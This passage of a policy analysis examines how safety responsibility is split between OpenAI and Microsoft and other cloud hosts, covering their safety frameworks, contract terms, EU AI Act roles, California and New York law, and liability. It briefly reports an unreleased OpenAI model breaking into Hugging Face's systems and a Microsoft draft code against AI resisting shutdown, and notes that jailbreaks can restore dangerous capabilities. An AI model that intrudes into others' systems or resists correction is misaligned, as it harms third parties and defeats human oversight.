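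The paper also advised developers to write contracts that make corrections "allowable actions with downstream users." Customers can read some of these terms, such as those that let AWS suspend customers for breaking its rules or the developer's, or for failing to answer its questions about possible misuse. The terms between the developer and the cloud partner, which would determine whether a developer can force a recall, are mostly confidential.

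O'Brien and colleagues also told developers to "carefully address situations in which partnering entities have access to model weights". They published this in September 2023, when Microsoft already had the weights of OpenAI's most powerful models. If OpenAI decided one of those models was too dangerous to use, it could remove the model from ChatGPT and its own API within hours. OpenAI would need Microsoft's cooperation, or a contractual right to demand it, to remove the model from Azure and Copilot.

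## Whose safety framework and usage rules govern now

OpenAI and Microsoft have each published a safety framework, a set of rules on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Each framework binds only the firm that wrote it, so the frameworks give OpenAI no authority over what Microsoft does with an OpenAI model and give Microsoft no vote on what OpenAI releases. The joint Deployment Safety Board handled such decisions in 2023, but OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a progress report for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, does not list it among OpenAI's review bodies. If the two firms disagree about a model now, they have to settle it under their contract, and they have published only summaries of that contract.

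### What each framework covers

OpenAI's main rules are in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). They cover capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development.

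Every covered model goes through automated tests, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report describes how the harm could happen, the protections against each route and the remaining risk. As under the first version, the chief executive makes the final decision, which OpenAI's board can reverse. The chief executive may also decide without the group's participation.

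*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues what its title states, and the framework's text gives that argument some support. OpenAI's chief executive may accept whatever risk remains. The company may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer, but it decides for itself whether it has met the last two conditions. A cloud partner that relies on the framework therefore depends on OpenAI's continued willingness to follow it.

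The framework covers every frontier model "that we plan to deploy externally", where "we" is OpenAI. It also covers significant changes in the conditions under which an existing model operates, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. OpenAI did not specify who has to make the change, so a Microsoft product that gave the model powerful new tools might count, but the framework contains no arrangement for OpenAI to learn of such a product. The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had a broader definition of deployment, which the 2025 text does not repeat. It took in the whole "spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact", which would easily include a small trial on Bing users in India.

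In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The newer framework sets a lower threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, but its scope is just as narrow. It applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to those it uses internally. It assigns legal responsibility to two OpenAI companies, one for the United States and one for the EU.

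Two details show how far OpenAI had its own services in mind. It promises to reconsider a model's risk report if, for example, the model's use or its integration into OpenAI's systems materially increases the risk, but it does not mention integration into anyone else's systems. It also lists ways it might learn of a safety incident, including automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. The list is not exhaustive, but it is odd that it omits cloud partners, which see far more of the traffic than the press does.

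Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers what Microsoft calls its most advanced AI models. Microsoft tests them on general benchmarks for skills such as scientific reasoning and software engineering at several points between the start of training and deployment. If a model shows frontier capabilities, testers assess it more deeply and may fine-tune it or give it tools to find out the most it can do. Microsoft rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. Microsoft must bring a high or critical rating down to medium or low before deployment, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision.

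Microsoft applies these tests to another firm's model if it "substantially" fine-tunes that model, which it defines as fine-tuning with more than a third of the computing used to train the original. When it does not know the original figure, it assumes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a very large amount of further training. A product team could add a system prompt, web search and filters, as Microsoft did for Bing Chat, without coming near it.

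Microsoft's framework is more naturally read as covering the company's own models, with a separate rule for third-party models that it fine-tunes. Microsoft describes it as governing "first party frontier model development". One sentence seems broader. It says Microsoft runs its first round of tests on "any model" that frontier AI laws cover, which, read alone, could include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Microsoft would hardly need the separate rule if that sentence already covered third-party models.

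| Framework | Deployment by a partner | Models made by another firm | Who decides | Can one firm block the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not mentioned. Covers deployments that OpenAI plans | Only as a baseline for judging OpenAI's own risks | OpenAI's chief executive or a designate; the board can reverse the decision | No. OpenAI can withhold its own release |
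| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Not mentioned. Covers models that OpenAI has deployed | No | As above, with the board of OpenAI Ireland overseeing risk for EU purposes | No |
| Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework | Microsoft gives information to firms that build on models | Only after very heavy fine-tuning by Microsoft | Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates, under board oversight | No. Microsoft can decline to deploy |

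### How Microsoft treats models it did not build

Microsoft reviews OpenAI's models. Its internal Responsible AI Standard is part of a general governance programme for all the AI it develops and deploys. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise*, reports that Microsoft has reorganised the standard around the parts of an AI service, including models, platform services and applications. An OpenAI model inside Copilot would presumably fall under the rules for applications, and one sold on Azure under the rules for platform services. But the four-level rating and the duty to reduce the risk to medium belong to the framework for Microsoft's own models.

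In July 2023, Microsoft voluntarily committed to independent red-teaming before releasing any highly capable model it might train itself (Microsoft, 2023). For OpenAI's models on Azure, it promised instead to refer customers to whatever red-teaming results OpenAI made available.

There is a reasonable case for leaving these tests to the developer. OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, which it may have to train separately. It would be wasteful for every cloud company to repeat the work, and a company without such a version would do it worse. But if the developer does the testing, the cloud company needs a rule for responding to bad results. Microsoft's framework does not require Microsoft to take any particular action if OpenAI's tests show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

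In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code under which its AI must never resist correction or shutdown, according to Hindustan Times' *Never resist correction, shutdown* (2026). "Its AI" could mean only the models Microsoft trains, or it could include assistants such as Copilot that run on OpenAI's models. Microsoft can train its own models to follow the code throughout their training. With an OpenAI model, it would have to add instructions or further training on top of OpenAI's own training, or persuade OpenAI to adopt the same code.

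### Two meanings of "high risk"

A partner could adopt the developer's rating. This would be difficult for OpenAI and Microsoft because they use similar words for different levels of danger.

OpenAI rates a model High for biological and chemical risk if it gives meaningful help in creating a known threat to a novice, defined as someone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft rates a model high-risk if it helps a moderately skilled person, such as someone with a scientific or technical education, to develop and deliver a known threat, and critical if it makes this significantly easier for a low-skilled person. OpenAI's novice could fit either of Microsoft's skill levels, so a model that OpenAI rates High might be critical by Microsoft's standard.

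The difference is larger in cybersecurity. OpenAI rates a model Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on such targets given only a general goal. Microsoft rates a model critical if it meaningfully helps a low-skilled person identify and exploit major vulnerabilities. Many models could meet Microsoft's threshold and still fall well short of OpenAI's.

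The two firms also measure a model's danger against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help in biology with that of the tools available in 2021. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools available now, including models that anyone can download. As those models improve, an unchanged model could become less dangerous by Microsoft's measure but not by OpenAI's. Microsoft's approach is better for deciding whether one more release matters, while OpenAI's is better for noticing that the total danger has grown.

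OpenAI and Microsoft also disagree about safeguards. In early 2025 OpenAI still scored its models again after adding safeguards, and could deploy only those that scored medium or below. It dropped this rule two months later and called re-running capability tests on a safeguarded model "flawed", likely because a model trained to refuse will score poorly even if a jailbreak can easily restore the capability. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately and can release a model that it still rates High. Under Microsoft's framework, the company still evaluates a model again after applying safeguards to ensure that its capabilities rate medium or lower.

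OpenAI has the better argument about method if the second test consists mainly of asking the protected model dangerous questions. Microsoft may do more, since its assessments include adversarial testing. Either way, the firms could examine the same model and safeguards and disagree about whether the model was ready for release. Neither framework contains a rule for converting one firm's rating into the other's.

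### What the contract says about access and exclusivity

The public terms of the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI are more specific about commercial rights than about safety. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property, including models and infrastructure, in products like Copilot. OpenAI's API was exclusive to Azure, and the contract ran until 2030.

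The October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. Those rights now cover models developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI), subject to safety guardrails, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. AGI roughly means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. An independent panel of experts, rather than OpenAI's board alone, would have to confirm that AGI had been reached. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential development methods would end earlier, either when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030.

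Microsoft may also use OpenAI's intellectual property to pursue AGI itself. OpenAI explained that, until the panel declares that AGI exists, models Microsoft develops this way are subject to computing limits well above the size of the systems used to train leading models in 2025. The limits restrict the scale of training rather than what the resulting model can do. Microsoft's own framework would apply to such a model because the model would be Microsoft's. OpenAI's framework would not apply, even though Microsoft had used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop the model.

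In return, OpenAI gained the freedom to provide API access to US national security customers on any company's cloud and to publish the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria. The term on weights is close to a safety rule, since nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded, but the published terms do not specify the criteria or who applies them. Microsoft could block a release if it helps apply them, but if OpenAI applies them alone, they add little to its own safety framework.

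The April 2026 amendment made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reports that Amazon had agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. AWS was to be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. OpenAI also added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion agreement with AWS.

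Exclusivity may have given Microsoft some power to slow OpenAI down. Unless the contract required Microsoft to host OpenAI's models, it could have refused one while the API ran only on Azure, leaving OpenAI few other ways to sell that model to developers. OpenAI can now take the model to AWS, which makes it less dependent on Microsoft's commercial wishes but also weakens any objection Microsoft raises.

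Microsoft announced that, under the amended terms, OpenAI's products will still appear first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". This wording fits a hardware shortage better than a safety dispute. The announcement leaves unclear whether the exception applies when Microsoft can host a model but wants another month to test it. If it does, OpenAI can go ahead on Bedrock, and Microsoft loses the first launch by being cautious. If it does not, a Microsoft safety review could delay the launch on every other cloud.

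The terms announced in January 2025 and April 2026 do not make Microsoft's right to use a model depend on OpenAI's safety rating, and the safety condition reported from October 2025 concerns post-AGI models. The full contract may well contain further conditions, since the lawyers who wrote compute limits into it had presumably thought about dangerous models. For models short of AGI, though, outsiders can confirm that Microsoft has a licence but not that OpenAI can suspend it.

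### A high-risk model in Copilot

Suppose OpenAI has rated a new model High for biological risk, and Microsoft wants to put it into Copilot before OpenAI finishes the safeguards.

OpenAI could not release the model without breaking its own framework. The framework's rule for this rating calls for safeguards "before external deployment", without specifying who must be deploying the model for the rule to apply. OpenAI might argue that a launch in Copilot counts. Microsoft might reply that it has a licence to use the model and never adopted OpenAI's framework. Both arguments would have some support in the published texts, and only the contract could settle the dispute. OpenAI could also decline to hand over the weights, unless the contract obliged it to deliver them or Microsoft already had a copy.

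OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The published terms do not make clear whether Microsoft's licence covers a model that OpenAI has decided not to release.

The same document divides a model's development and use into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. Internal deployment means use by OpenAI's employees for practical work, and external deployment means wider availability to people and organisations. A Microsoft team building a product on an unreleased model does not clearly fit either definition. A partner usually needs a model before its launch to build anything with it, and the Indian trial of GPT-4 began with a partner that had an unreleased model.

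Now suppose OpenAI has finished the safeguards and approved the model for ChatGPT. Its framework lists three main ways to keep a dangerous capability from malicious users: training the model to refuse and to resist jailbreaks, monitoring use and stopping abusers, and giving access only to people OpenAI trusts. Microsoft receives the trained refusals with the weights, although further training may weaken them. OpenAI's monitoring and user checks do not cover Copilot, because Microsoft handles its users and traffic. If the case for releasing the model depended on those two protections, it does not hold for Copilot until Microsoft supplies equivalents.

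OpenAI's framework sensibly requires it to assess the safeguards for each "proposed deployment", so a case built for ChatGPT does not automatically justify a different deployment. But the rule covers the Copilot launch only if somebody proposes that launch to OpenAI. OpenAI's February 2025 progress report listed "alerting partners" as a deployment safeguard, and those partners may have included cloud companies. The framework it published two months later does not include alerting partners among its examples.

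Microsoft's copy of the weights needs protection too. OpenAI requires strict limits on access to any model it rates High. Microsoft has comparable rules for its own high-risk models, including encrypted weights and access only for core research, safety and security teams. But its framework applies those rules only to models that go through its frontier tests, which would exclude an OpenAI model that Microsoft had not heavily fine-tuned. Neither framework commits Microsoft to OpenAI's standard, though Microsoft no doubt protects such valuable files and the contract probably requires it to.

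OpenAI's rating would not trigger Microsoft's frontier framework, because Microsoft did not train the model. The launch would go through Microsoft's review for applications. A careful reviewer might refuse to approve a model with a High biological rating, or demand strong filters first. Microsoft could also apply its frontier rules voluntarily. The documents leave this to Microsoft's judgement.

The texts are much clearer on the reverse case, in which OpenAI wants to release a model that Microsoft considers too dangerous. Microsoft can keep the model out of Copilot, but its framework gives it no power over ChatGPT, and the April 2026 amendment allows OpenAI to sell the model elsewhere. Microsoft cannot stop the release unless the joint board still operates or the contract contains a veto that neither firm has announced.

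Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company is to halt development of a model with the more serious Critical rating until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that rating. By August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical. In the same period, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the two events added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said it required stronger safeguards during development and before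 release.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the steps the company took to make the release acceptable. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks and to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk. It also added monitoring for harmful behaviour by the model itself whenever Astra uses tools in "our external deployment". OpenAI does not receive prompts from Azure or Bedrock, so it cannot run this monitoring there in the ordinary way. The cloud companies may run OpenAI's monitor, or their own version of it, inside their systems. If they do neither, "our external deployment" covers only OpenAI's services, and customers elsewhere use the same Critical model without this monitoring. The training against jailbreaks works on every platform, but the extra caution works only if whoever runs the platform tells the model which users have been flagged.

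Because OpenAI trained Astra, Microsoft could offer it on Azure without applying its own test for a model this dangerous. If Microsoft had trained Astra and rated it Critical, its executives could have approved the release only after seeing a case that safeguards had reduced the risk to medium or low. OpenAI's rules allowed the model to be sold while still rated Critical, provided the safeguards were strong enough.

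### Which usage policy applies

A safety framework restricts the firm that releases a model, while a usage policy restricts the customer. Two firms' usage policies can conflict, with one forbidding something that the other allows. A customer who has agreed to both must obey the stricter rule, but one who has agreed only to the cloud partner's policy may be free to ignore the developer's.

The applicable rules therefore depend on where the customer buys the model. A developer can apply its rules to its model on another company's platform, as OpenAI does on Bedrock and Anthropic does on Azure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no equivalent provision.

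OpenAI's and Microsoft's rules might conflict over political campaigning. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and chose to address it partly by banning the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. Microsoft's framework describes a ban on using its generative AI services to harm people, organisations or society, including by deliberately misinforming or manipulating users. If a candidate's office wanted help with an honest fundraising letter, OpenAI's rule, as it stood in 2025, would forbid it, but Microsoft's ban would not, because the letter neither deceives nor harms anyone. Microsoft may still restrict campaigning in other terms.

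If the office used ChatGPT, OpenAI could detect the breach and close the account. If it used a chatbot that a consultancy had built on Azure, Microsoft would handle the traffic, and its own ban would not cover the office's use. OpenAI's rule refers to "our tools", which might or might not include a model that another company sells. OpenAI could write its prohibition into its agreement with Microsoft, but Microsoft would still have to enforce it against its own customers.

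Split control also applies to manipulation on a large scale. OpenAI and Microsoft both now list harmful manipulation as a severe risk, and both are still working out how to test for it before release. OpenAI suggests in its governance framework that system-level measures such as monitoring after deployment may be the best protection against influence operations. Microsoft does that monitoring on Azure, so OpenAI is relying on a safeguard that it does not operate when a cloud partner hosts its model.

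Enforcing its usage policies in-house can also help OpenAI improve later models. Its platform safety teams write the policies, monitor use of the models, act against violations and pass what they learn to the teams that work on safety earlier in development, so a new form of abuse on ChatGPT can lead to a change in the next model. This is harder to reproduce between firms because, on Azure, it depends on Microsoft reporting the abuse.

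National security customers may face a similar choice between sellers. Since October 2025 OpenAI has been able to give them API access on any cloud, and Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models on Azure. If OpenAI refused to permit a particular use, an agency could ask Microsoft instead. Microsoft might also refuse, either on principle or because its contract with OpenAI required it to. If Microsoft agreed, the published terms do not show whether OpenAI could stop the sale.

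## What the law asks of each firm

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft is mostly confidential, but the statutes that bind the two firms are public. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act, which gives one set of duties to the firm that supplies a model and another to the firm that builds a product on it. That division fits Copilot fairly well but fits a hosted model badly, because the cloud partner is then selling access to a model that another firm trained, for use in a product that someone else built.

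### Roles under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to firms that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products, from an AI system, such as a finished chatbot. The European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the definitions. A **provider** develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. A **downstream provider** builds a model into an AI system, whether it trained the model itself or gets it from another firm under contract. A **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

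The term "deployer" is confusing. In ordinary speech, Microsoft deploys OpenAI's model, but under the Act the deployer of Copilot is the law firm or hospital whose staff use it. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) find the Act's vocabulary unhelpful and reserve "deployer" for the firm between the developer and the user.

For Copilot, OpenAI is the model provider, Microsoft is the system provider, and a business that uses Copilot is the deployer. The roles would be the same for Bing Chat if Microsoft launched it today, except that most of its users would be consumers, who have no role under the Act.

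Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), if OpenAI hands a model to Microsoft in the United States, OpenAI still becomes the model's provider once Microsoft's product reaches the EU market. If OpenAI has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU from the model's distribution, Microsoft becomes the provider instead. One clause in a private contract could therefore move all the model duties from OpenAI to Microsoft. Nothing suggests that their contract contains such a clause, and OpenAI has published its own plan for complying with EU law.

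A customer that builds on a hosted model has the role that Microsoft has with Copilot. For example, an insurer that builds a claims assistant on Azure and runs it under its own name is both the provider and the deployer of that system, while OpenAI remains the provider of the model. The closest example in the guidelines is a developer that uploads a model to another firm's online repository, but Microsoft also runs the model on Azure, filters its answers and monitors its users.

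The Act is least clear about the role of Microsoft, the firm that hosts the model, sees the traffic and can cut off a customer. The Act defines distributors as firms that make an AI *system* available, but here Azure sells a model. A regulator could argue that the model and Azure's filters together amount to a system, which would make Microsoft its provider, but none of the guidelines' examples of providers covers this case.

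### The Indian trial under today's EU rules

The AI Act defines the event that the joint safety board's published rules left vague, though the Act did not exist in 2022 and would not have covered users in India. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The guidelines set no minimum number of users, and their examples include building a model into a chatbot that people reach through a website.

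If Microsoft ran the same trial in the EU today, it could argue that the Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market. The argument would be weak for a live search engine with ordinary users. The Act also exempts some tests in real-world conditions, but these generally require participants' informed consent, and the users in India did not know which model was answering them.

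The trial would probably count as a release, and OpenAI would be the model's provider. OpenAI would owe the Commission documentation, and perhaps a notification, because of a launch it had not ordered and might not know about. EU law would settle what counts as a deployment, but it would place the model duties on the firm with the least control over this one.

### The duties of each role

A model provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give separate documentation to downstream providers, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what downstream providers receive: the model's intended tasks and acceptable use policies, its architecture and input and output formats, the tools and infrastructure needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its data. The provider must offer this without being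 asked and keep it up to date for as long as the model is in use.

Microsoft would have learned fairly little from these documents about how GPT-4 might behave in Bing. Evaluation results belong in the file that authorities receive only on request. They are not on the downstream list, so a developer could meet the listed requirements without handing over its test reports. But the downstream documents must make the model's "capabilities and limitations" understandable, so OpenAI could hardly leave out a serious known weakness.

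Providers have stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also test the model adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

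Split control makes the last two duties harder to meet. OpenAI must secure the infrastructure, but Microsoft and Amazon own the data centres that run the hosted copies. OpenAI must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines as failures of an AI *system* that lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; or breaches of fundamental rights. If one of these happened in a product built on Azure, Microsoft or its customer would probably hear of it first. OpenAI could meet both duties only through contractual promises from its partners.

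The product's provider has lighter duties unless the Act classes the product as high-risk, as it does with some systems used in hiring or credit scoring. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots must be identified as automated and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Microsoft is responsible for both in Copilot. A deployer that publishes a deepfake must label it. The Act requires system providers to report serious incidents only in high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A general assistant like Copilot would not normally be high-risk, so Microsoft would not have to report serious incidents in it under this rule even after those dates.

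### When a change makes the partner a model provider

A firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the firm can't know or estimate the original's figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Microsoft's framework uses the same measure.

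If a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, Microsoft would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations on further training to become a provider. That threshold is twice the amount of computing at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a new model. Changes that involve no training, such as Bing Chat's metaprompt, do not count toward it.

The Commission conceded in its guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the test, which it called forward-looking. It has good reason to set the bar high, since thousands of businesses fine-tune models for harmless purposes and could not prepare the documentation required of a frontier developer. But the amount of computing used measures how much work a firm has done on a model, and even a short training run can weaken a model's refusals. The Commission called the threshold indicative and said each case needs its own assessment, so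 it could in principle treat a small but dangerous modification differently.

A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the firm also takes on the stricter duties for the modified version, including notification.

It may also be hard to tell who changed a model. When an Azure customer fine-tunes an OpenAI model, the customer chooses the data, Microsoft supplies the tools and holds the copy, and OpenAI trained the original. The Commission suggests in the guidelines that control over the weights may be an important factor. That points towards Microsoft, even though the customer decided to make the change.

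### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The original GPT-4 would therefore still be in its grace period, but GPT-6 Astra is not. The Commission can now inspect a model, restrict its market access and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

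The Commission's AI Office supervises all general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office also oversees an AI system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, or if the system is built into a search engine or platform that the EU has designated as very large. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes that the second of these powers comes from the 2026 amendments. National authorities oversee all other AI systems.

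Bing is one of the designated search engines. The rules apply to familiar services as follows, leaving aside the exceptions for certain high-risk uses.

| Service | Model provider | System provider | Deployer | Supervisor of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI | A business that uses it | AI Office |
| AI chat inside Bing | OpenAI | Microsoft | Usually none | AI Office |
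| Copilot in office software | OpenAI | Microsoft | A business that uses it | National authorities |
| Insurer's assistant on Azure | OpenAI | The insurer | The insurer | National authorities |

When Microsoft's office software uses an OpenAI model, one authority examines the model and another examines the product, although a fault may come from the way the two interact. If Microsoft replaced that model with one it had trained itself, the AI Office would take over supervision of the product.

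The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August (the 24th according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or the 29th according to Mondaq). One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The other covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though it has reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. OpenAI could describe its monitoring of ChatGPT in detail, but it would need Microsoft's help to answer fully about use on Azure.

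If the Commission ordered only OpenAI to withdraw a model from the EU, whether Microsoft and AWS had to switch off their copies would depend on their contracts, unless the Commission acted against them too.

The Act also gives the firms ways to report each other. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that a company that builds on another firm's model can complain to the Commission that the model's provider has broken its duties, including the duty to share information. Microsoft could file such a complaint against OpenAI because Copilot builds on OpenAI's models, but hosting those models would not be enough. OpenAI could use the general complaints tool to report Microsoft's products that fall under the AI Office's authority. Neither firm seems likely to complain about the other, since their partnership is worth billions of dollars to each.

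Employees might be more willing to report a problem. The AI Office runs an anonymous inbox for people, including contractors, who have a professional connection to a model provider or to a provider of systems that the office supervises. An employee who learned of an unapproved trial in Bing could report it there instead of having to approach a director leaving a meeting.

### The Commission's questions to Microsoft about Bing

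The Commission dealt with a partner product under the Digital Services Act before it could enforce the AI Act. The Digital Services Act is an EU law that requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In March 2024 the Commission asked Bing, Google Search and six large platforms how they were managing the risks of generative AI, such as false answers and deepfakes that might mislead voters.

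Microsoft's reply did not satisfy the Commission. On 17 May 2024 the Commission sent the company a legally binding request for internal documents and data about Copilot in Bing and Image Creator by Designer. Microsoft had until 27 May to answer and faced fines of up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover if it did not. Both features relied on OpenAI's models, but the Commission sent the request to Microsoft because Microsoft ran the search engine.

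The Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings over the two features afterwards. But it did open a formal investigation into X, the social network, in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images connected to the chatbot Grok appeared on the platform, Help Net Security reported. In both cases it approached the operator of the service.

This approach lets the regulator begin without first working out whether the model or the application is at fault, but the operator may lack some of the answers. Microsoft could describe its filters and the complaints it had received, but part of the explanation for why the model invented facts about an election lay in OpenAI's training records. However, the Digital Services Act allows the Commission to question other firms that may know something about a suspected breach.

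### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts nearly all its duties on the developer. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large" frontier developer and must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law covers Microsoft for any model it trains itself above the compute threshold, but hosting OpenAI's model or building a product on it does not make Microsoft a frontier developer.

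The law's definition of "deploy" suits split control better than the rest of the statute does. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. OpenAI therefore deploys a model when it gives Microsoft a copy to build into Bing, and must publish a transparency report by then, even if the public has not yet seen the model. The definition excludes providing a model primarily for development or evaluation, so OpenAI could give Microsoft an early copy for testing without publishing anything. The law would place no new duty on Microsoft if it then released that copy to the public.

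SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A cloud partner that discovers an incident may report it, as any member of the public may, but the law does not require it to tell the state or the developer. Because the 15 days run from the developer's discovery, a partner that does not tell the developer can delay the report without either firm violating SB 53.

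New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulates large developers rather than the firms that host their models. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, which is less time than California allows. That deadline is demanding for an incident on the developer's own service, but it does no more than California's to help the developer learn about incidents on another firm's cloud.

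### Who pays for the harm

An injured person has to sue for compensation, because fines do not provide it. With a partner product, that person can choose between at least two firms to sue.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts must take into account reasonably foreseeable use and a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. If a fault in the model caused Copilot to injure somebody, Microsoft could have to pay as the product's manufacturer and then try to recover some of the money from OpenAI.

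American courts are working out each firm's liability case by case. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes four legal routes that plaintiffs have used, including product liability and agency law, under which one party answers for what another does on its behalf. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge treated a chatbot as a product and declined at that stage to treat its output as protected speech. She also let the family pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. In *Mobley v. Workday*, another court allowed a claim that a recruitment software supplier had acted as the employers' agent. These early rulings let claims continue but do not establish what share of damages a model developer would owe.

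Hilbert would determine each firm's share of responsibility by tracing human decisions through the layers of a system. The developer chooses the training goal and data. The firm that releases the product, often a different company, chooses the audience, system prompt and safeguards. Users write the prompts, and someone has to monitor for harm afterwards. At each layer, a court would ask how specific the decision was and how foreseeable the result was. For Bing Chat, OpenAI would answer for the model's tendencies, and Microsoft would answer for releasing it without a limit on conversation length. Hilbert concedes that the law still lacks a good way to decide "who owes what share" when many parties build one system.

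OpenAI and Microsoft can divide the cost between themselves by contract, but they have not published how they do so. In a dispute over how much each owes, Microsoft would hold the conversation logs and OpenAI would hold the training records, so each would need the other's evidence to prove it was not at fault.

### One responsible firm or two

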